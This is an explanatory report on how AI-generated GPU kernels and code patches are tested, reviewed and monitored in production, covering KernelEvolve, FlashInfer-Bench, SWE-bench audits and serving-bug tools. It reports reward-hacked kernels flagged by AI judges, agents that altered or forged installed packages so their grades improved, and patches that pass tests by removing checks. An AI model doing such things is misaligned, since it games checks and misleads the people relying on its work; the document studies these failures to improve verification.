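Comparing token probabilities uses still more information. A right-or-wrong score reduces a whole answer to one bit, although the model computes a probability for every possible token at every step. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92 with the old kernel and 0.85 with the new one. It answers "Paris" both times, so only the probabilities show the change.

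To make this comparison, a tester feeds both versions the same fixed text and records the probabilities they assign to each next token. The fixed text matters, because if each version wrote its own answer, the texts could diverge and there would be nothing to compare. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p · ln(p / q),

where p is a token's probability with the old kernel, q is its probability with the new one, and the sum covers all possible tokens. D is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. In the example, if all other tokens are treated as one, D is 0.92 · ln(0.92/0.85) + 0.08 · ln(0.08/0.15), or about 0.023. If each GSM8K answer had 150 tokens, the benchmark would supply almost 200,000 such comparisons in place of 1,319 verdicts.

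The method needs a tolerance, because correct kernels also change the probabilities slightly. The team can measure the size of this change by comparing two versions it trusts, or the same version at two batch sizes. A large D shows that the new kernel behaves differently, but not that it is worse, because a kernel more accurate than the old one will also produce a difference.

A test on a fixed text would normally miss a faulty decode kernel, because the server processes a given text with its prefill kernels. To test the decode kernel, the tester has to make the server process the text token by token.

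### KernelEvolve's route at Meta

In April 2026, Meta reported that kernels from KernelEvolve had raised the inference throughput of its Andromeda advertising model by more than 60% on Nvidia GPUs, and the training throughput of another ads model by more than 25% on Meta's own MTIA chips. Meta says the system optimises code that serves trillions of requests a day, and that it does in hours what takes experts weeks. Most of these models rank ads rather than write text, so a slightly wrong score can change which ad someone sees without the viewer being able to tell.

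In *KernelEvolve* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an engineer specifies an operation, a type of chip and a performance goal, and a language model writes candidate kernels with the chip's documentation in its prompt. The system compiles each candidate, tests it, measures where it spends its time and passes the results back to the model. A candidate's score is PyTorch's running time divided by its own, or zero if it crashes or fails the correctness test. The search for one convolution kernel took 300 steps. As with Kevin's scoring rule, a wrong kernel that passes the test is scored on its speed, just as a correct one is.

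The candidate file contains the kernel, a PyTorch baseline that defines the right answer, and a function that produces the test inputs, all written by the model. Meta's instructions to the model prohibit incomplete tests and calls to outside libraries. Fixed software then turns the three parts into a test script. Having the model write the baseline and inputs lets Meta test many operations automatically, but it weakens the test. If the model gets the operation wrong, it can make the same mistake in the kernel and the baseline, and their outputs will match. An independent baseline would be safer, and for standard PyTorch operations one already exists.

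The published template uses square matrices of standard normal numbers as inputs, with sides of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. Sarkar's softmax bugs never appeared at these regular sizes. The system also runs kernels on shapes from production, which is a much better test for models whose shapes hardly change.

### The tests behind Meta's 100%

Liao and colleagues report 100% correctness for KernelEvolve's kernels in two evaluations. The first covered 160 basic PyTorch operations on three types of chip (Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI350 and Meta's MTIA v3), or 480 combinations. The second covered all 250 KernelBench problems.

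The correctness test for the 480 combinations was PyTorch's allclose function, with a tolerance that depends on the number format. Meta's April post instead describes the check as "bitwise accuracy" against the reference, which would require identical output. The paper's description is more believable because a bitwise test would reject many good kernels over harmless rounding differences.

The 100% means that the system eventually found a passing kernel for every task, not that every kernel it wrote was correct. The search discards failing candidates and continues, and the convolution search produced many failures. If the test accepts some faulty kernels, a longer search has more chances to find one. Shah and Shrestha audited other kernels, but their audit is reason enough to treat a perfect score on such a test as weak evidence of correctness.

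KernelBench's tolerances may also be too loose for production data. Liao and colleagues publish the mean and spread of the data for their convolution. The values are much smaller than standard normal numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.041 for the inputs and 0.048 for the weights. Each output is a sum of 288 products plus a bias, so if the values are independent, a typical output is about 0.05. KernelBench's absolute tolerance of 0.01 for 16-bit numbers would allow an error of a fifth of that output.

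One generated convolution kernel, whose code is public, correctly keeps its running total in fp32 even for 16-bit inputs and fills the empty slots of a block with 0, which is right for a sum. But its optional cache could cause a silent error. The kernel rearranges the model's weights before the main computation, and the cache stores the result so that later calls can skip this step. The cache identifies weights only by their memory address, shape, device and number format. If a server loaded updated weights into the same memory, the kernel would use the old copy. A test that never changes the weights between calls can't detect this error. The published benchmark runs with the cache switched off.

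### Choosing a kernel by shape

For each type of chip, Meta's KernelEvolve tests kernels in advance and deploys the fastest. The software falls back on PyTorch or the chip maker's library for inputs where the generated kernel is slower. One kernel for Meta's Wukong model combines two matrix multiplications and runs two to four times as fast as PyTorch on inputs with up to 64 features. With more features the advantage shrinks, so the software switches to PyTorch.

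This rule exists for speed, but it also makes errors less likely by keeping the generated kernel away from many shapes it wasn't intended for. Errors are still possible, because a kernel can be fast and wrong at the same size. Another generated kernel looks up IDs in a sorted table with a binary search that always halves the range 20 times. The published measurements use tables of 100 to 10,000 entries, and 20 steps are enough for about a million. In a much larger table, the search would stop too early and could report a known ID as unknown. The rule for choosing a kernel therefore needs correctness limits as well as speed limits, such as the largest table the kernel can handle.

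Meta lists the steps from an engineer's request to a "fully validated kernel, ready for production deployment". The list includes neither human code review nor a trial on a small share of live traffic, though Meta may do both at a later stage. Liao and colleagues write about continuous validation and safe rollout, but the published tests mostly cover single kernels, and the whole-model results measure throughput.

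### Replacing kernels without a merge

Normally a developer has to edit a server's code before it can use a new kernel, and that edit triggers the CI tests and everything after them. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes this manual step as a bottleneck and removes it with apply(), a function that sits between the server and its kernels. For common operations from the FlashInfer library, the server's operator only has to set one environment variable to use it.

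Before the server starts, apply() reads a local collection of test results and discards those with an error above a threshold the operator can set. From the remaining results, it indexes the fastest kernel for each combination of features, such as array shapes. During serving, it looks up each call in this index and runs the matching kernel. The lookup takes one to two microseconds and slowed whole requests by less than 0.8%.

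The test results in the collection thus serve the same purpose as the merge gates. Xing and colleagues produce them by comparing each kernel with a PyTorch reference on about 50 inputs. They recorded the input shapes while running three open-weight models in SGLang on people's conversations with chatbots, so the shapes are much more realistic than KernelBench's. They kept the recorded values only where these affect speed or correctness, and used random numbers elsewhere. Each kernel can run in a separate process, so it can't read the reference's answer from leftover memory.

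What counts as correct depends on the type of kernel. An ordinary kernel fails if any output is NaN, infinite, or outside the tolerance around the reference. This check catches kernels that produce non-finite values from ordinary inputs, but not those that turn a NaN into a zero.

The rule is looser for low-precision formats such as 8-bit numbers. In the paper's example, only 95% of the outputs have to be within tolerance, so 204 outputs in a row of 4,096 could be wrong by any amount. This allows for the occasional large rounding error, but a kernel that never writes the last 200 positions would also pass. Mistakes at the end of a row or block are one of the most common kinds of bug, and the rule is weakest at catching them because they often affect only a small share of the outputs. FlashInfer-Bench also records each kernel's largest error, and an operator can use the threshold in apply()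 to exclude such a kernel. Another simple safeguard would be to require that wrong outputs be scattered rather than clustered at one end.

Sampling kernels, which pick the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, need a different test because two correct runs can return different tokens. Xing and colleagues run the kernel many times and compare how often it picks each token with how often it should. They add the absolute differences and halve the total. If three tokens should appear in 50%, 30% and 20% of runs but appear in 48%, 33% and 19%, the result is (2 + 3 + 1)/2, or 3%. The kernel passes if the result is below a set limit and it never picks a token that the server's settings exclude.

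The index is safer than choosing a single kernel, because apply() can select different kernels for different shapes. But two batches with the same array shapes can divide their tokens differently among users. One of the vLLM bugs Shi found appeared only with a particular arrangement of sequences, so a test on another batch of the same shape could have missed it.

Xing and colleagues used apply() to swap three versions of a normalisation kernel into SGLang, one from FlashInfer, one written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and one written by GPT-5. At batch size 64, FlashInfer's version took 0.0112 milliseconds, Gemini's took 0.0160 and GPT-5's took 0.0247. The time for a whole request rose in the same order, from 934 to 939 to 1,055 milliseconds. The experiment shows that the replacement works and affects speed as expected. It measured only latency, over four requests per setting, so the results don't show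 whether the model's answers stayed the same.

FlashInfer-Bench does not yet cover kernels that work across several GPUs, so it could not have tested the setting in which vLLM 0.20.0 broke gpt-oss. The paper also lists better correctness checks against reward hacking as future work.

An operator who uses apply() in production should treat the index as part of the release. Otherwise a new test result can change which kernel the server runs after its next restart, with no code change for CI to test or a maintainer to revert. The operator should therefore freeze the collection, switch apply() on and run the full accuracy tests with the exact kernels that will serve users. If something goes wrong later, the operator can quickly return to the original kernels by switching apply() off.

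## How much does code review add to passing tests?

Tests check a change only on the inputs they run. A reviewer reads the code and can object to anything in it, including a branch that no test has reached. How much review adds depends on how many bad changes pass the tests and how many of those the reviewer notices. There is far more data on this for ordinary software than for kernels, because dozens of AI agents have attempted the same programming tasks and researchers have rechecked the results.

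A change that passes its tests can still be incorrect, meaning it does the wrong thing in a situation it should handle. It can also work but be unfit to merge, for example because it duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. When the concern is silent errors in a server, incorrect changes matter most. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 33 studies and warns that labels such as "correct" and "resolved" often don't make clear which of several things the evaluators measured.

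### Patches that pass their tests and are wrong

Much of this research uses SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of edits). The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass with the patch, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI had software engineers screen in 2024.

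Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked three agents' patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct. The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the patches failed.

The researchers then had a language model write tests that give different results on the agent's patch and the developers' fix. It found such tests for 29.6% of the patches. A bug report may allow both behaviours, so a difference isn't always an error, and the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 28.6% of the 77 certainly incorrect and estimated that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong.

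One example comes from SymPy, an algebra package. With a certain setting switched off, creating a point with real coordinates failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. This removed the error, as the test required, but SymPy then also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

Later studies found very different rates of wrong patches among those that passed, depending on how thoroughly the researchers tested them. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests written by a language model, improved the program that reads the test results, and found 169 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as passing. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents at the end of 2025. *UTBoost*'s tests rejected 105 of these patches (1%), while *SWE-ABS*'s tests rejected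 2,184 (19.8%).

Yu and colleagues built their stricter tests in two steps. A language model first wrote tests for the code around each fix, including lines that no earlier test had run. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and a new test to reject each one. Running the additional lines increased the number of tasks on which the new tests rejected at least one patch only from 190 to 198. The tests aimed at wrong patches increased it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result it affects, so a report of which lines the tests run is weak evidence that they would detect a fault there.

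New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests required incidental details of the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before counting rejected patches. Without those 53 tasks, the tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. Of 100 rejected patches the researchers read, 47 had faulty logic and another 35 fixed the main case but not the others.

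For instance, one task asked agents to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", and 25 patches passed it although they would fail on a password stored as a number. Testing a kernel only on convenient array sizes has the same weakness.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests also often reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`,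 a name that the description doesn't give, so a correct patch that used a different name would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. OpenAI also found that, for some tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce the developers' fix or the task's wording from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken.

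*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the benchmark from its original makers, corrects 391 of the 731 public tasks and discards 89. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the remaining 642.

Weak tests were the main defect in only 34 of those 480 corrected or discarded tasks, and those 34 make up 5% of the original benchmark. In OpenAI's audit, human reviewers gave weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of tasks, and AI agents for 4.1%. Yu and colleagues tried to get wrong patches past the tests, and found gaps in the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified's tasks and a similar share of a sample from SWE-Bench Pro. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Dan and colleagues list each task under one defect only, while Yu and colleagues count a task if even one patch that passes the original tests fails the new ones. Still, a five- to tenfold difference suggests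 that people who read tests miss most of the gaps in them. A reviewer who approves a generated kernel because its tests look thorough is relying on the same kind of judgement.

### Patches that pass but that maintainers would not merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports on a review of 296 AI-written patches by four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the patches. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

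To see how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years ago. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides all acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark score.

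Part of this gap comes from incorrect patches, which maintainers rejected for failing to fix the reported problem or breaking other code. They rejected the rest mainly for poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's standards. METR's study therefore doesn't show that half of the passing patches were wrong. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments and revise their code. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could fix many of the quality problems.

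FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, turns maintainers' standards into a fixed list of criteria. Open-source developers write the tasks for projects they maintain and spend more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They mark a criterion as a blocker if they wouldn't merge a patch that fails it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

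In one task, the agent had to route every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero even though it had no observable fault.

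Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These are average scores, not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. For example, a model whose patches clear the blockers in 60% of attempts and earn 76% of the points in those attempts would score about 45.6%.

Version 2.0 gives more weight to what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a bug report covers one piece of code and a neighbouring piece has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A patch that misses the second bug leaves some behaviour wrong, so the score combines incorrect code with code that only falls short of a project's standards.

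GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 but scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved 97.5% and scored 17.7%. The tasks differ, so review standards explain only part of the gap. SWE-Bench Pro V2's instructions state the behaviour that the hidden tests check, while FrontierCode leaves much of it for the agent to work out. (Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how such agents are measured.) A request to speed up a kernel also leaves much unstated. It rarely specifies how the kernel should treat NaNs, which batch sizes it will receive or how much rounding error the model can tolerate.

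Merged code isn't always correct either. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition reports that its audits often found subtle problems in the merged versions. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in a merged change, and Cognition reported the hole to the project.

### What a person can see in a kernel

Code review helps most with code that the tests never ran, or ran only under favourable conditions. Any reviewer who knows what a ReLU does would question the special case for one array shape in GPT-5.5's kernel. A careful reviewer could also spot the fixed number of steps in Meta's table search, or the risky weight cache in its convolution kernel. All three kernels can pass tests, but each problem is visible in a few lines of code.

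Missing code is harder to notice. The matrix multiplication that lacks its second barrier looks like a normal kernel. To find the fault, a reviewer has to check what separates each read and write of shared memory from the next. Wrong numbers can be just as hard to spot. A reader would have had to recompute Gemini's constant in Gallego's experiment to see that it was wrong.

Other faults depend on facts that aren't in the code. The line that can overflow in vLLM's normalisation kernel is harmless unless the server's settings allow millions of tokens in one pass. A reviewer could have added up the array sizes in Wafer's kernel, but would also have needed to know the chip's shared memory limit. Rounding is similar, because the code shows that a running total is in fp16 but not how many terms will be added or whether they will cancel.

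A reviewer who sees only the patch can also miss changes the agent made elsewhere. Dan and colleagues report that some agents, cut off from the internet, altered stored copies of outside packages or set up a forged version of one. Neither change appears in the patch. The benchmark used to run its tests in the environment where the agent had worked, so these changes could affect the grade. It now applies the patch to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there. A team can do the same with a generated kernel by building and testing it on a clean machine.

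Length also makes kernels harder to review. The human-written patches in METR's study changed about 17 lines on average. Some of OpenAI's kernels for its Jalapeño chip run to about 3,000 lines, and they contain threads, barriers and memory layouts that ordinary Python code doesn't. If maintainers disagree about 17-line patches to projects they know well, reviewers would probably do worse on such kernels.

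Careful reading takes time. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that the audits had flagged, about two hours per task. A kernel search can produce hundreds of candidates, so it makes sense for people to read only the one that has passed every other check. If the agent then revises that kernel in response to a comment, someone needs to read the new version too, because a change to one loop can make a barrier elsewhere insufficient.

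### How many faults do reviewers catch?

SWE-bench Verified provides a rough measure of what expert reviewers miss. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, and OpenAI kept 500 that it considered sound. The 2026 audit found flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks it examined, so at least 16% of the 500 had the kinds of problems the first reviewers were looking for. The true share may be higher, because the audit left out tasks that o3 solved consistently. The reviewers were judging tests and descriptions, not kernels, but they had a clear list of things to look for, which many code reviewers don't.

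Reviewers also reject sound code. The maintainers in METR's study asked for changes to about 15 of the 47 patches that their own projects had already merged. Some of those patches may have had real faults, and standards change over the years. But the maintainers rated the merged patches, on average, as 90% of the way to acceptance, so many of the rejections were probably over details. A rejection is weak evidence that a patch is incorrect unless the reviewer names an input on which it fails.

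A kernel team can measure its reviewers by planting known faults in the kernels they review, as researchers do to measure tests. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted faults, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%. The planted faults should include missing barriers and overflowing indices as well as wrong formulas, because otherwise the overall rate could hide a kind of fault that nobody catches. The result depends on how closely the planted faults resemble the ones models make.

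### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had tightened its review rules in response to a series of outages. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The briefing listed as one cause new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. Amazon already reviewed code, but junior and mid-level engineers would now also need a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change.

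Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that none had involved AI-written code, which is hard to reconcile with a "trend". The disagreement may partly be about terms, because an engineer who follows an AI tool's advice makes an AI-assisted change without merging any AI-written code. The briefing was internal, so outsiders can't easily check either account, and the case is poor evidence that generated code caused the outages.

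The Decoder's report doesn't show whether senior approval works, because it gives no figures for how many faults the senior engineers have found or how long they spend on each change. Under the rule, a senior engineer with no GPU experience could approve a kernel without being able to tell whether its barriers are in the right places. For kernels, the reviewer's knowledge of the chip and the server probably matters more than seniority.

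### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every candidate instead of only the last one, and sometimes finds problems that tests miss, as it did with Kimi K2.6's hinge loss kernel in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

The audit of fast kernels also shows how much two AI reviewers can disagree. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, flagged 48 different kernels as reward hacks between them, but they agreed on only six. One judge alone flagged eight, and the other alone flagged 34.

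Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.9% counts only the four confirmed hacks among the six kernels that both judges flagged. If every kernel that only one judge flagged were also a hack, the share would be 46 of 453, or 10.2%. If none were, only four of the stricter judge's 40 flags and four of the other's 14 were right. So at least one judge either missed many hacks or raised mostly false alarms.

Counting only the kernels that both judges flag is a cautious choice for research, but a team deciding what to merge should have a person read every kernel that either judge flags. In this audit, that would have meant reading 48 kernels instead of 453, which is manageable. It still wouldn't cover other kinds of bugs, since the judges were looking only for hacks.

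SWE-Bench Pro V2 reports both false alarms and misses, though for audits of tests and instructions rather than kernels. An AI agent compared each task's instruction with its tests and the developers' fix, and a language model examined failed attempts to see whether the task had caused the failure. The two audits flagged 200 tasks, after a person had checked some of the flags. Engineers then found that 45 of the 200 were false alarms.

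The audits also missed many tasks whose tests required something the instruction never stated. Dan and colleagues list 141 such tasks. The audits found 47, and a final review of the whole benchmark found the other 94. Most corrections from the final review were short additions, such as an exact value or the order of two items, so the audits may have caught the worse cases. But a kernel that misses a small unstated requirement, such as the order in which its caller expects two outputs, can make every result wrong.

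### Stronger authors and more convincing mistakes

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied whether AI judges keep up as the agents they assess improve. Three judge models read patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and decided whether each patch solved its task. The patches came from 35 versions of a simple coding agent, most of them built on different models. Li compared the verdicts with the benchmark's test results.

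The judges accepted more failed patches from strong agents than from weak ones, even after Li accounted for differences between tasks. The same happened with eight versions of a second agent, OpenHands, where the rank correlation between a version's ability and the judges' false acceptance rate was 0.94 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). This is probably because a strong agent's wrong patches look more like correct ones.

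But the study treats every patch that fails its tests as wrong, and OpenAI's audit shows that SWE-bench Verified's tests reject some correct patches. Strong agents probably write more of these correct but rejected patches. When a judge correctly accepts one, Li's study counts that as a false acceptance. No one has independently reviewed the patches, so it's unclear how much of the trend this mislabeling explains.

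The finding matters to any team that uses an AI reviewer to estimate how many of its generated kernels are sound. Suppose the team has tested the reviewer on kernels by an older model and knows that it accepts 90% of sound kernels and 20% of faulty ones. If the reviewer accepts a share q of some new batch, the usual estimate of the share that is really sound is

(q − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20).

Now a newer model writes the kernels. Of these, 60% are sound, and the faulty ones are convincing enough that the reviewer accepts 40% of them. The reviewer therefore accepts 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%, of the batch. The formula estimates that 71% are sound, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 70% is. This happens because the formula divides by 0.70, which enlarges the error that the new model introduced.

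In Li's data, corrections based on an older version of an agent raised the typical error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li therefore recommends checking a sample of the current version's output directly. For kernels, this means running the strongest available tests on a sample of the new model's accepted kernels after each model change.

### Do models from the same family share blind spots?

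A second reviewer helps only by catching faults that the first one misses. If each misses 20% of faulty kernels and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%. If they miss the same faults, that figure stays at 20% and the second review adds nothing. The same applies to a model that reviews its own work, because whatever led it to write a fault may also keep it from noticing that fault.

There are reasons to expect some overlap. Li cites earlier studies in which language models used as judges gave higher ratings to their own output and to text that was more predictable to them. Those studies were about judging answers in general, not about finding bugs. Wu and colleagues point out that when the same model writes a patch and its test, the test can repeat the patch's misreading of the task. KernelEvolve's model-written baselines carry the same risk.

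Neither Li's study nor the kernel audit directly measures the effect of model family. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had both written kernels for Zhang and colleagues' study, but the overall counts of flags don't show whether either judge was more lenient towards its own kernels. Choosing a reviewer from another company may not be enough anyway, because Li's judges came from more than one company and all made mistakes that varied with the agent they were judging.

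A fair test would have two models review each other's faulty kernels as well as their own. Suppose model A misses 30% of the faults in its own kernels and 20% of those in model B's. A may have a blind spot for its own faults, or its faults may be harder to find. If B misses 25% of A's faults and 15% of its own, the gap is ten points for both reviewers, and there is no sign that A has a blind spot. If B misses A's faults and its own equally often, A's additional ten points probably come from reviewing its own code.

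Until someone publishes such a test for kernels, using a reviewer from another model family is an easy precaution. Hiding the agent's summary from the reviewer seems to matter less. Li showed judges the agent's closing message in a random subset of cases and found no significant effect on how often they accepted failed patches.

When Dan and colleagues' engineers reworded an instruction while repairing SWE-Bench Pro, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, wrote a solution from the new text. They released the new wording only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A kernel team could take a similar precaution by having a model from another family write a slow, simple version of the operation from its description, without seeing the kernel or its tests. If the two versions disagree by more than rounding allows, one of the models has made a mistake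 or the description is ambiguous, and a person can find out which by looking at a specific input instead of searching 3,000 lines of code.

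## How are faulty kernels found once they are serving users?

Once a faulty kernel is in service, it shows up mainly in the answers users get, which are poor evidence of a fault. Most services choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and models make mistakes even when every kernel is correct. A user who gets a wrong answer will probably blame the model. If the fault appears only at certain batch sizes or on a busy server, asking again may bring a good answer, and the user then has no reason to report anything.

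### How much correct engines differ

Changing the inference engine can change a model's answers even when tokens aren't sampled randomly. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five inference engines, including vLLM and SGLang, and on Hugging Face's Transformers library as a reference. They used the same weights, number format (fp16) and GPU throughout. Each engine processed one request at a time and was set to choose the most probable token. The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points on GSM8K, where a small DeepSeek model scored 78.47% with Transformers and 61.87% with Ollama.

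Kernels had little to do with that gap. Ollama added a start marker to the prompt and penalised repetition. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67 points in a separate run. Another engine, LMDeploy, also added the marker and scored 78.24% once it was removed. With matching prompts, LMDeploy, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp scored within a quarter of a point of the reference.

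Numerical differences affected scores more on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, than on GSM8K. When Pape and colleagues switched off optimisations one at a time or replaced a kernel, GPQA scores moved by up to 3.54 points (seven questions), some up and some down, while GSM8K scores moved by at most 1.06 points. Some individual answers changed even where the total stayed the same. One source of variation was an LMDeploy kernel that picks between exactly tied tokens according to which thread finishes first.

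An operator therefore learns little from comparing its score with one that somebody else got on another engine, and far more from comparing two versions of the same engine with identical prompts and settings. Background variation is probably larger on a live server than in this study, because the scores of vLLM and SGLang shifted slightly again when the researchers processed four requests at once.

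### Ekka's search for the first divergence

Even a bug that causes a large loss of accuracy can take a long time to trace. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a vLLM bug that took vLLM's developers three months to find, although it lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark. When asked for the price of a sandwich order, the model worked through the sum in fluent sentences but answered $100 instead of $29. In Gemma 3, five out of every six layers look only at a window of recent text, but vLLM had applied that window to all of them.

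One study collected 90 silent errors reported in vLLM and SGLang and examined the 70 that developers had resolved. Kernels accounted for 24.5% of the causes and numerical precision for another 19.4%. The rest were in the servers' own logic or in the code that defines each model. The most common symptom was a lower benchmark score, which any of these causes could produce.

In about half the cases, developers had compared the faulty engine with a trusted one. Ekka automates that comparison by running the same prompt on both engines and recording the output of each component. An AI agent then works out which components correspond. For example, attention begins by multiplying each token's numbers by three weight matrices, which vLLM does in one combined step and Hugging Face in three. The agent writes code that joins Hugging Face's three outputs, of 1,024, 512 and 512 numbers per token, into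 one list of 2,048 to compare with vLLM's.

For each pair of outputs, Ekka computes

R = ‖suspect − precise‖ / ‖trusted − precise‖

where "suspect" and "trusted" are the low-precision outputs of the two engines and "precise" is the trusted engine's fp32 output. The bars stand for the overall size of a difference, the square root of the sum of its squares. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the trusted engine's rounding error is 0.02 and the suspect's error is 0.021, R is 1.05. If the suspect's error is 0.08, R is 4. Ekka's threshold is 1.5. In the researchers' measurements, at least 99% of correct components had an R of 1.41 or less, while faulty ones ranged from 3.13 to about 1,094.

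Every component after a faulty one gets bad input, so Ekka looks for the earliest point from which R stays high. If R is high at only one point and then returns to normal, the agent has usually misaligned the outputs.

Because R is computed over a whole array, it can hide an error in a few positions. Suppose an output has 4,096 numbers, each with a rounding error of 1 unit, which gives an overall error of 64. If one number is off by 50 units instead, the overall error rises to about 81 and R is only 1.27. R might therefore stay below the threshold for a kernel that slightly corrupts the last entry of each row.

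Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real bugs from vLLM and SGLang. Each run lists three components as possible causes, and the list included the faulty one in 80% of cases on the first attempt and 88% with five attempts. A diagnosis cost about $30 using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and a newer model may do better.

The 80% applies to bugs that were fairly easy to reproduce. The researchers could use only 12 of 36 resolved bugs in model code or kernels, and they added five newer ones. They left out seven that needed a particular type of GPU, nine in models too large for their hardware, and four that needed older software or very specific combinations of requests or text lengths. Many kernel faults fall into these excluded groups.

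Ekka also found the causes of four bugs that already had open bug reports, and developers confirmed all four causes. The researchers also count one of these bugs, in a FlashInfer kernel, among the 17. Ekka can shorten the search for a cause from months to hours, but somebody first has to notice that the answers are wrong and find a prompt that reproduces the error.

### Errors that need several requests at once

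Ekka is poorly suited to faults that depend on what else the server is doing. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a tool that looks for these faults. GRIEF sends a server a timed schedule of requests and then varies the schedule, for instance by moving requests closer together, cancelling one halfway or joining parts of two schedules. It keeps the variations that put the server under pressure or produce odd behaviour, and varies those further.

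When an answer changes, GRIEF has to rule out ordinary rounding as the cause. It replays the requests and looks at the first token that differs. If the replay gives the new token a probability of 0.41 and the original one 0.40, rounding could have changed the choice, and GRIEF drops the case. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.001, it reports a fault. This avoids many false alarms, but it would also miss a faulty kernel whose errors are only large enough to change close choices.

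GRIEF found 15 faults in vLLM and SGLang, and developers have confirmed ten of them. Some slowed or crashed the server. Seven, all confirmed, corrupted the server's stored data or let one request interfere with another. The breakdown by type accounts for only 13 of the 15 faults.

Zhao and colleagues tested how such a fault affects users by giving the model Qwen3-8B mathematics problems alone, alongside a harmless request, and alongside a request that triggered a fault in the KV cache. The harmless request made no difference. The triggering request caused the model to read stale cache entries and return fluent, well-formatted answers, some with the wrong number. When the researchers changed the trigger's text, the wrong answers stayed bit-for-bit identical, so they depended on the timing of the requests rather than the text.

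These faults come from how the server manages shared memory, not from a kernel's arithmetic. But a kernel that reads the wrong part of the cache would produce the same symptoms, and a test that sends one request at a time could miss both kinds of fault.

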